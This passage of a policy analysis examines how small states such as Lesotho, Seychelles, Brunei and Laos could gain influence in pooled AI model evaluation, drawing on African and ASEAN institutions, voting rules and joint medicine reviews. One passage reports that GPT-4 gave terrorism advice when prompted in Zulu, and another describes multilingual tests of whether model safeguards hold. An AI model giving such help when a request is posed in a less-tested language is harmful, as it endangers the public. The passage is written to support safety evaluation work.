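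In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) proposed that the Council first set up a working group on AI safety and then a permanent regional task force to check that models in use met its safety standards. They also expected the Council to avoid heavy regulation, because its purpose is to promote the industry. There is no sign of the task force yet.

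Kenya comes closest to having a national AI evaluator, though it does not seem to have one. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* lists Kenya among the ten members of the international network of government AI evaluators. Wiaterek and colleagues overlook this membership when they describe Africa as excluded from the network. Kenya's representative at the network's launch in 2024 was a diplomat, its special envoy for technology, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya's 2025 national strategy would only "potentially" create a safety institute, according to *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*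 describes newer plans, including a cabinet committee, a draft policy and an AI bill, but mentions no operating institute.

South Africa's draft AI policy of April 2026 proposed a National AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm Bowmans. The government withdrew the draft after 16 days because at least a tenth of its academic references were fictitious, as DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) recounts. An AI tool had probably invented them.

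The shortage of expertise extends across the continent. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured had taken concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 countries, reports that most countries have regulators with relevant powers but little technical ability to assess AI risks.

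Meanwhile, smaller groups of countries have begun to cooperate. East African Community ministers had a draft AI strategy before them in November, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). In July, six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared governance framework in an initiative led by the advocacy group Niyel, according to *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026). Tech.Africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* describes a project in which Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo are pooling data and expertise on African-language AI, building on Nigeria's national programme. Seychelles, Cabo Verde, Lesotho and Eswatini belong to none of the three groups. If joint evaluation grows out of groups like these, other countries could settle the methods before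 the smallest states join.

### Equal votes and outside money

Every country has one vote in the AU's Assembly of heads of state, so Nigeria, with well over 200 million people, has the same vote as Seychelles. The Assembly decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority, which means 37 of 55 states. Votes are more equal than in the EU, but on the measure used earlier, each AU country would decide the outcome in about 0.5 per cent of the possible combinations of votes, compared with about 3 per cent for Malta in the EU's qualified-majority votes.

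AU decisions also bind governments much less tightly than EU law does. Paul Kagame, the Rwandan president who led a reform of the organisation, complained in 2017 that the Assembly had adopted more than 1,500 resolutions and that there was no easy way to tell how many of them had been carried out. A vote to evaluate a model would achieve little unless somebody had the staff, money and access to do the evaluation.

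The AU sets members' contributions mainly by the size of their economies. Under the scale that governments agreed in 2018, the top tier consisted of Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa, which together paid about 45 per cent of the members' share. But the members' share is only part of the budget. Outside partners, with the EU among the largest, have paid for roughly two thirds of it in recent years, including most of the programmes. The five big contributors therefore cover about

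1/3 × 45 per cent = 15 per cent

of the whole, and the partners cover more than four times as much. If money brings power, as resource-dependence theory predicts, then Lesotho should worry less about Nigeria than about the donors.

The AU is aware of this problem. Its strategy recommends that AI development rely primarily on African investment, but it also proposes a regional fund that would draw on development and philanthropic money. So far, outside partners are prominent. The French development agency and the British foreign ministry helped organise the OECD's workshop. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa launched another group, the AI Leaders Collective, with the Digital Impact Alliance, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

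A donor can influence an evaluator without dictating results, by choosing which tests to fund. For example, it may prefer to pay for tests of election disinformation when Eswatini would rather know whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in siSwati. This form of dependence hardly arises in the EU, because the Commission's budget comes from the member states and the AI Act defines its task.

### Joint medicine reviews in southern Africa

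Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing medicines together in 2013 under a scheme called ZAZIBONA, after the first two letters of each country's name. It has since grown to cover the Southern African Development Community, a bloc of 16 states that includes Lesotho, Eswatini and Seychelles but not Cabo Verde, which is in West Africa.

A review works roughly as follows:

1. A company sends the same application to several of the participating countries.
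2. Assessors from one country write a first report, and assessors from another check it.
3. Assessors from the participating countries discuss the reports at a joint session and agree on one list of questions for the company.
4. The group recommends approval or rejection, and each national authority then makes its own decision.

In roughly its first seven years, the group considered about 300 products and took a median of about nine months to reach a joint recommendation. National reviews in the region often took considerably longer. This comparison somewhat overstates the scheme's speed, because national authorities must still approve a product after it is recommended, and some have been slow to act.

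National officials do all the assessing in southern Africa's medicines scheme, as they do most of it for the European Medicines Agency. The region had no central agency when the scheme began, though donors supported it and the World Health Organization gave technical help. Four regulators with modest budgets could start the scheme because each already employed people to review medicines.

ZAZIBONA divides its members by capacity. Active members can assess applications and inspect factories, and they do the work. Non-active members can follow the reviews and use the results. In the early 2020s there were nine active members and seven non-active ones. Population explains the division badly:

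| Country | Approximate population | Status in the early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Namibia | 3 million | Active (founder) |
| Botswana | 2.5 million | Active (founder) |
| Lesotho | 2.3 million | Non-active |
| Eswatini | 1.2 million | Non-active |
| Seychelles | over 100,000 | Non-active |
| Angola | over 35 million | Non-active |

Botswana has hardly more people than Lesotho, but it is much richer and had a regulator that could do the assessment work. Angola has far more people than either but did not take part as an assessor. Size does matter for the smallest states, since Seychelles would need a very large share of its scientists to run a full medicines regulator.

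A similar rule for AI would have advantages for the smallest states. A few capable countries could start testing without waiting for all 55 governments, and Lesotho could use the findings without first hiring evaluators. The rule would also reflect differences in expertise more openly than the EU's AI Board does by giving each member state an equal seat.

The active members would choose the tests, see the raw results and learn from doing the work, while the others would receive only the conclusions. The gap between the two groups could widen with every evaluation. If a country had to show that it could evaluate an advanced model from start to finish before becoming active, perhaps no African government would qualify today. If doing one part well were enough, such as writing and scoring tests in one language, Cabo Verde might qualify with two or three specialists.

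As in the EU, companies need approval before they can sell a medicine, so ZAZIBONA doesn't have to rely on them to share data voluntarily. African governments have no comparable power over the developers of general-purpose models. The OECD lists taxes on local revenue and conditions for market access among the few levers these governments have.

### The African Medicines Agency

The AU has tried to build something more permanent for the whole continent. Its Assembly adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and the treaty entered into force in November 2021, after 15 states had ratified it. The agency got its first director general in 2025. If an AI evaluator also took six years to get a director, the models that prompted governments to create it would be long obsolete by then.

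Around 30 states had ratified the African Medicines Agency treaty by 2025, but South Africa and Nigeria, two of the continent's largest economies, had not. Both have strong medicines regulators, so without them the agency has fewer experienced assessors as well as less money. A small state in an AU pool for AI supervision might therefore be harmed more by large states staying out than by large states dominating it. EU governments can't stay out in this way, because the AI Act applies to every member state whether or not it finds the AI Office useful.

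South Africa is, however, an active member of ZAZIBONA. A strong regulator may find it easier to share work with its neighbours than to accept a new institution above it. South Africa is only one country, and it may have had domestic reasons for the delay. But its case suggests a dilemma for small states. An informal group of evaluators would probably attract the countries with expertise sooner, but a treaty would guarantee Seychelles a place.

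Every state that has ratified the medicines treaty has a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, the agency's highest body, but not on the board that oversees the agency's work. Five of the board's nine members are heads of national regulators, one from each AU region. Seychelles is one of 14 states in the eastern region. If those states took strict turns, Seychelles would hold the seat for one three-year term every 42 years. In practice, the region's stronger regulators would have a good case for holding it more often.

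Seychelles was nevertheless among the first 15 states to ratify, as shelter theory predicts. But larger states such as Algeria and Ghana also ratified early, so being small cannot have been the only reason to ratify.

### Rwanda's influence as a host

Rwanda has about 14 million people, too many to count as a small state here, but it produces less than 1 per cent of Africa's GDP. It has gained influence over African technology policy far out of proportion to its economy, mostly by offering to host things.

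Smart Africa grew out of a 2013 summit in Kigali, where seven countries adopted its founding manifesto. Kagame chairs its board. In April 2025 Rwanda's technology ministry and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works with the World Economic Forum, hosted the summit that endorsed the Africa AI Council. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, then became one of the seven ministers on the Council. Wiaterek and colleagues report that the Rwandan centre, the Kenyan firm Qhala and the Carnegie Endowment are helping to write the Council's strategy and run its secretariat. The African Medicines Agency is also based in Kigali.

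The role in the secretariat may be the most valuable of these, judging by the long dispute over the AI Office's control of the AI Board's procedures. Rwanda also built up its own competence, and its medicines regulator met the World Health Organization's standard for a stable, well-functioning system in 2024, two years after the AU chose Kigali as the agency's seat.

Still, these are signs of access and prestige rather than influence over decisions. The Council has published too little for outsiders to identify a recommendation that Rwanda altered. Rwanda's position also owes much to one president who has made technology a priority for over two decades. Seychelles could host a meeting but would struggle to fund and staff a permanent institution. Rwanda's gains do not automatically help Lesotho, which would still have to persuade whoever wrote the agenda, but in Kigali instead of Addis Ababa.

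### Voice and dependence in an African pool

Lesotho or Seychelles would have a better chance of changing which model an African evaluator tested, or how, through the work they offered than through their votes. Testing models in African languages is the obvious work to offer. Wiaterek and colleagues note that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu, and Segun and colleagues want test suites for at least 25 African languages. Such tests need people who know the language, but no special access to the model.

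Small African states have a narrower opening than Estonia. More people speak Sesotho in South Africa than in Lesotho, and the same is true of siSwati and Eswatini, so a South African university could do this work without either country. Cabo Verde and Seychelles have creole languages that few outsiders speak, but an evaluator with money for 25 languages might not choose one with 100,000 speakers. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has helped build open benchmarks covering more than 100 languages, according to the OECD. A specialist in Seychelles could contribute to these without waiting for the AU.

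Small states might see more of the evidence than Malta does. An African evaluator without the AI Office's powers would have fewer company secrets to protect. It would mostly test models through ordinary accounts, or run models whose weights anyone can download, and it could share every answer with all 55 governments. However, these results would reveal less about the most dangerous capabilities. If a developer offered deeper access, it would probably insist on confidentiality, and only the active members would sign the agreement.

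Like Cyprus, Lesotho could not check a difficult evaluation itself. But it would be freer to look elsewhere, because AU membership would not oblige it to accept a single supervisor. It could work with South Africa, use published findings from Britain or Brussels, or follow another African group. It would probably also keep the final decision, as national authorities do under ZAZIBONA, and could refuse to use a model in its clinics or schools. On Hirschman's argument, these options would give Lesotho somewhat more bargaining power than Malta has. But each alternative would still make it rely on someone else's tests. Refusal would also have limits, because a government can keep a chatbot out of its ministries much more easily than off its citizens' phones.

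Taking part would put a heavy burden on the smallest states. The AU's strategy lists expensive travel and a lack of technical expertise among the reasons Africans miss international discussions of AI. A ministry in Maseru with one AI specialist would lose that person for several days for each meeting in Addis Ababa or Kigali. Donors often pay for such trips, but this lets them influence which meetings the specialist attends.

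## Small states in a possible ASEAN arrangement

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no common evaluator of AI models, but Singapore, one of its smaller members with about six million people, already leads international tests of them. Indonesia has about 285 million people, around two fifths of ASEAN's population, but much less experience of testing models. Population is therefore a poor guide to which members would depend on others in a pooled arrangement.

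ASEAN has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Brunei, with under half a million people, and Timor-Leste, with about 1.4 million, are clearly small. Laos has nearly eight million people and Cambodia more than 17 million, so neither would count as small in the EU. But both are poor countries with few AI specialists, and in an ASEAN pool they would face much the same problems as Brunei.

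### The AI Safety Network and the guides

In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as AI Safe. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as voluntary and non-binding. Its tasks include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards, but CADE does not list testing models among them. The leaders left the funding to their digital ministers and asked Malaysia to work out the details.

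Malaysia had proposed the network and led the preparations. The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* reported that the office in Kuala Lumpur would probably open in early 2026. That January the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). But in July ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising that the network would be "formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). By early December there was no public sign that the office had opened, and no published budget.

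ASEAN's guides on AI are also voluntary. The first, adopted in February 2024, is for organisations that develop or use AI commercially and includes recommendations to governments, as VOV World reported. It advises companies to decide who is responsible for an AI system, how far humans should be involved in its decisions, how to manage its data and models, and what to tell the people it affects. In January 2025 the digital ministers approved a second guide, on generative AI, and a roadmap to 2030. Kao calls the first guide a "baseline standard", but no ASEAN body checks whether anyone meets it.

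The guides are also the best evidence of a small state's influence in the region. The four areas of advice in the 2024 guide are almost identical to those in a framework Singapore published five years earlier, and Singapore hosted the meeting at which ministers adopted the guide. The guide on generative AI follows the outline of another Singaporean framework. Singapore's influence is much easier to trace than any that Malta or Cyprus has had on the EU's AI Board. Other members may have accepted Singapore's text so readily because it did not oblige them to do anything.

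ASEAN has one binding agreement that covers AI, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. Ministers signed it in November 2026, and it should enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). The agreement is mainly about digital trade, but it also provides for cooperation on AI.

### Who has tested models so far

ASEAN does not seem to have evaluated any model as an organisation. The closest thing to a joint evaluation in the region was an exercise Singapore's digital regulator ran in late 2024. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get biased answers out of four language models, in English and in their own languages. Five were ASEAN members: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. One of the models was SEA-LION, which a Singaporean government programme develops for the region's languages. The others came from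 Anthropic, Meta and Cohere.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then led a more systematic exercise for the international network of government evaluators, of which Singapore is the only ASEAN member. The participants, who included Japan, Britain, Kenya, France and the EU, tested two open-weight models in ten languages. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. Both the models' safeguards and the AI judge worked better in some languages than in others.

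The European Commission took part in an evaluation led by Singapore, which has about as many people as Denmark. No small EU member has publicly led anything similar. But Singapore could lead the evaluation because it was voluntary and the models were open. Singapore had no power to make a developer hand over a closed model, and the participants did not need one.

Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste took part in neither exercise. Brunei still benefited from the second because its ten languages included Malay, Brunei's official language. The other three countries did not benefit in this way, since Khmer, Lao and Tetum were not included.

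### Depending on a smaller neighbour

If ASEAN began evaluating models now, Singapore would probably write most of the tests, and Cambodia, with about three times Singapore's population, would depend on it. Resource-dependence theory can account for this, but a classification by population alone would put Singapore among the weak states.

Brunei and Singapore have exchanged their currencies at par since 1967. Because Singapore's economy is so much larger, its central bank in effect sets monetary policy for both countries. Brunei could end the arrangement but has kept it for nearly 60 years, presumably because it works. Shelter theory would predict this, and would also predict that Brunei will be happy to use Singapore's AI tests, especially as Malay is an official language in both countries and both governments would worry if an AI system failed in Malay.

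Laos has less reason for confidence. Few people in Singapore speak Lao, so a Lao test would compete with Singapore's own work. Thailand, whose main language is closely related to Lao, might be a better partner. Timor-Leste would have more trouble finding a suitable partner.

Singapore also has its own interests. Its government funds SEA-LION, and many American and Chinese technology companies have their regional headquarters there. Its evaluators could still be impartial, but a neighbour that could not read the test logs would have to take that on trust. Malta has the same problem when the Commission evaluates Mistral.

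Singapore also cannot guarantee access to the most advanced models. When the US government cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, the order covered Singaporeans as well as Europeans. Brunei would then depend on Singapore, which would depend on developers abroad.

Singapore will have a chance to build something more formal when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. The plans its digital minister, Josephine Teo, presented in June 2026 focus instead on shared AI tools for smaller firms and easier use of data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore will also try to align members' approaches to AI governance. That effort could produce common tests or another guide.

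The chair can achieve a good deal in a year. Malaysia used its turn in 2025 to get the AI Safety Network adopted, and the Philippines used 2026 to promote AI for small businesses. The post rotates alphabetically, so Brunei, Laos and Timor-Leste should each get it about once every 11 years without winning an election.

### A veto and an equal bill

Under ASEAN's Charter, members decide by consultation and consensus. If they cannot agree, their leaders may decide how to proceed, but the leaders also normally seek consensus. Laos can therefore block a common rule that the other ten members want, a power no EU member has in AI supervision.

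Getting something done is much harder. Suppose each of the other ten members supported or opposed a proposal at random. They would all support it with a probability of

(1/2)^10 = 1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.1 per cent

If every member had a veto, Laos's support would make the difference in about 0.1 per cent of cases, compared with about 3 per cent for Malta in a qualified-majority vote. The figure is the same for Indonesia. It exaggerates how often proposals would fail, because real governments negotiate until they agree, but it correctly reflects that a veto gives a state more power to block a proposal than to get one passed. Laos could block a common testing standard, but it couldn't make anyone in Singapore test a model in Lao or stop Singapore from testing whatever it likes.

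The veto also matters less when the rules are voluntary, because a government that dislikes them can ignore them. It would matter more if ASEAN moved towards binding rules or a common budget. Laos could then use its veto to demand Lao-language tests, though Stefanova's study of vetoes in the EU suggests that other members would look for a way around the veto. One already exists, since a few willing members can test models together without ASEAN's approval.

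Another problem with a veto is that a country may use it to benefit a larger country it depends on. In July 2012, ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in 45 years. Cambodia, then in the chair, had refused to include the disputes in the South China Sea, and critics blamed its closeness to China. Whether or not China asked for that refusal, Cambodia could also block a plan to publish ASEAN tests of Chinese models, and the main beneficiary might be China.

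Money follows an equally strict rule. Under the Charter, all members pay the same amount towards the ASEAN Secretariat's operating budget, so

budget = number of members × what the least able or willing member will pay

In the late 2010s the common budget was roughly $20 million a year, or about $2 million from each of the ten members at the time. A $2 million contribution would be about 0.1 per cent of Timor-Leste's GDP of around $2 billion. Singapore's economy is more than 200 times larger, so the same contribution would be negligible. But Singapore cannot raise the common budget by paying more unless every other member does too.

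Equal payment protects small members from a large state that pays for everything and expects to get its way, but it leaves the common body with little money. ASEAN makes up for this with voluntary funds, host countries and outside partners, and AI Safe will probably have to do the same. Malaysia is to host the AI Safe secretariat, which should give it some of the advantages Rwanda has gained as a host in Africa.

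Small members can also host. In the chair's statement from its May summit, ASEAN (2026) looked forward to the start of a regional climate centre in Brunei. It also welcomed the first shared supercomputer open to all members, which has 4.2 petaflops of computing power. That equals about four to 60 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the type of arithmetic. At the upper end, Brunei and its neighbours could test large open models on the supercomputer, if researchers in other fields left them enough time.

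### What an economic watchdog suggests

Southeast Asia already has a shared supervisor of a kind. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) monitors the economies of China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and the ten older ASEAN members. AMRO, which is based in Singapore, began as a company in 2011 and became an international organisation in 2016. Its economists visit members, look for financial risks and report what they find. Their work supports a $240 billion arrangement under which members lend each other foreign currency in a crisis.

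AMRO avoids ASEAN's funding problem by not requiring equal payments. Under its *Agreement Establishing ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office* (2016), members pay most of its costs in proportion to their commitments to the lending arrangement, and Singapore pays for the office. For every $10 million of shared costs, China (with Hong Kong) and Japan pay $3.2 million each, Singapore pays about $380,000, and Brunei pays $2,500. If ASEAN's 11 members split the same bill equally, Brunei would owe about $909,000.

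In return, votes partly follow the money. Each member except Hong Kong gets 3.2 basic votes, plus one vote for every billion dollars it has committed. AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026) gives the results:

| Member | Commitment, $ billion | Share of commitments | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 76.8 | 32.0% | 28.41% |
| China, without Hong Kong | 68.4 | 28.5% | 25.43% |
| South Korea | 38.4 | 16.0% | 14.77% |
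| Hong Kong | 8.4 | 3.5% | 2.98% |
| Indonesia | 9.104 | 3.793% | 4.37% |
| Singapore | 9.104 | 3.793% | 4.37% |
| Brunei | 0.06 | 0.025% | 1.16% |
| Laos | 0.06 | 0.025% | 1.16% |

Singapore would have the same vote as Indonesia because population would not count. Brunei's share of the votes would be about 46 times its share of the funding, and nearly all of its votes would be basic votes.

AMRO's governing committee first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, and the arithmetic becomes rather bleak for Southeast Asia:

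- China, Japan and South Korea have 68.6 per cent of the votes even without Hong Kong, so they can carry a decision without any ASEAN member.
- The ten ASEAN members have 28.4 per cent. Blocking takes more than a third, so they cannot stop a decision even if they all oppose it. With any one of China, Japan or South Korea on their side, they can.
- Neither China with Hong Kong nor Japan can block alone, since each has 28.4 per cent. Adding Indonesia brings either of them to 32.8 per cent, still just short. Adding Brunei or Laos as well brings it to 33.9 per cent, which is enough.

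Brunei can occasionally decide the outcome, as a fourth state can in the EU's AI Committee, but several other countries could do so in its place.

ASEAN members have two better protections. First, a meeting needs a majority of the deputies who represent members and two thirds of the voting power. Each member may appoint two deputies, except Hong Kong, which may appoint one, so there can be 27. If any seven ASEAN members stayed away, only 13 deputies would remain and the committee could not vote. Second, changes to the founding agreement need consensus, so Laos can stop the large contributors from rewriting it.

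Members disclose little about how the committee reaches decisions, so it is unclear how often the voting rules matter. However, every director from 2011 to 2025 came from China or Japan. Both countries cared a great deal about their standing from the start. MacroScan's *ASEAN Financial Safety* describes how finance ministers balanced the two rivals by giving China, together with Hong Kong, the same contribution as Japan.

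An AI evaluator on this model would give Brunei professional evaluations for almost nothing. Brunei would also sit on the committee that approves the budget and work programme, reviews reports and decides what to publish. Malta has no such rights over the EU's AI Office.

AMRO's information rules and China's role in the organisation would be harder to copy. Members don't have to give AMRO information that would reveal the affairs of individual companies. Economists can manage with national statistics, but nobody can evaluate a closed AI model without information from the company that made it. China's role would be more awkward because many of the best open models are Chinese. Under AMRO's rules, China could block publication of a critical evaluation with the help of Hong Kong, Malaysia and Cambodia. The United States, which produces most of the leading closed models, would have no vote and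 no duty to cooperate.

AMRO also leaves out Timor-Leste, perhaps the ASEAN country that most needs shared expertise. To become a member, Timor-Leste would have to join the lending arrangement and get the committee's approval.

### A playbook for small states

Singapore and Rwanda have tried to give small states a voice outside regional bodies through the Forum of Small States. Singapore founded the forum at the United Nations in 1992, and it now includes more than half of the UN's members. Its digital branch dates from 2022, according to allAfrica.

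In May 2024 Singapore and Rwanda announced plans for a playbook on the secure design, development, evaluation and use of AI systems, according to The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states*. They presented it that September. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states* describes it as a compilation of good practices from different countries. Rajah & Tann's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* notes that it addresses the particular difficulties of small states, such as scarce funding and small domestic markets.

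A compilation like this can save an official in Dili or Valletta several weeks of work, but it cannot get them access to a model, and there is no traceable case of it changing an evaluation. Singapore is probably the clearest beneficiary so far. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes the country as a convenor and norm-setter in AI policy.

The forum may be more useful than the document. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister told the UN that countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution for AI, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The forum's members could form a majority in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. But the Assembly can't compel a developer to cooperate, and small states disagree about technology as much as large ones do.

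### What Brunei could do that Malta could not

Suppose doctors in Brunei discover that a popular American chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines when asked in Malay, and the government wants somebody to test the underlying model.

No ASEAN body has to answer Brunei's request. Brunei could raise the matter in ASEAN's working group on AI, or ask Singapore informally. Singapore might well agree, since its own Malay speakers use the same chatbot. Malta has a formal way to ask the Commission, but would not be entitled to an answer about the model either. Brunei's chances of changing what gets tested may therefore be no worse than Malta's, as long as Singapore shares its concern. If the same problem arose in Lao, Laos would do better with a formal channel like Malta's, because it could not count on Singapore to share its concern.

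Like small states in an African pool, Brunei might also see more of the evidence than Malta would, because Singapore could test a model in Malay without special access and share all of its answers. It could not do this as freely if the test concerned biological weapons.

If Brunei doubted the result, it could seek help elsewhere more easily than Malta can, because several governments are competing to help Southeast Asia with AI safety. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published a text that provides for cooperation with ASEAN through AI Safe. Australia wants to spread its safety standards in the region, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). Malaysia has asked for closer work with China on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory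 guardrails* (2026).

By Hirschman's argument, this competition should give Brunei more bargaining power. Malta has almost no choice of supervisor, but its supervisor, the Commission, can fine the developer. None of Brunei's partners has the Commission's powers. If the developer refused to cooperate or to fix the fault, ASEAN could not demand the model's weights, impose a fine or order a recall, and Brunei's market is too small for its own threats to have much effect.

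Taking part takes a lot of Brunei's time, since ASEAN holds more than a thousand meetings a year. Brunei would probably learn more by lending an AI specialist to Singapore's institute for six months. The specialist could write the Malay tests.
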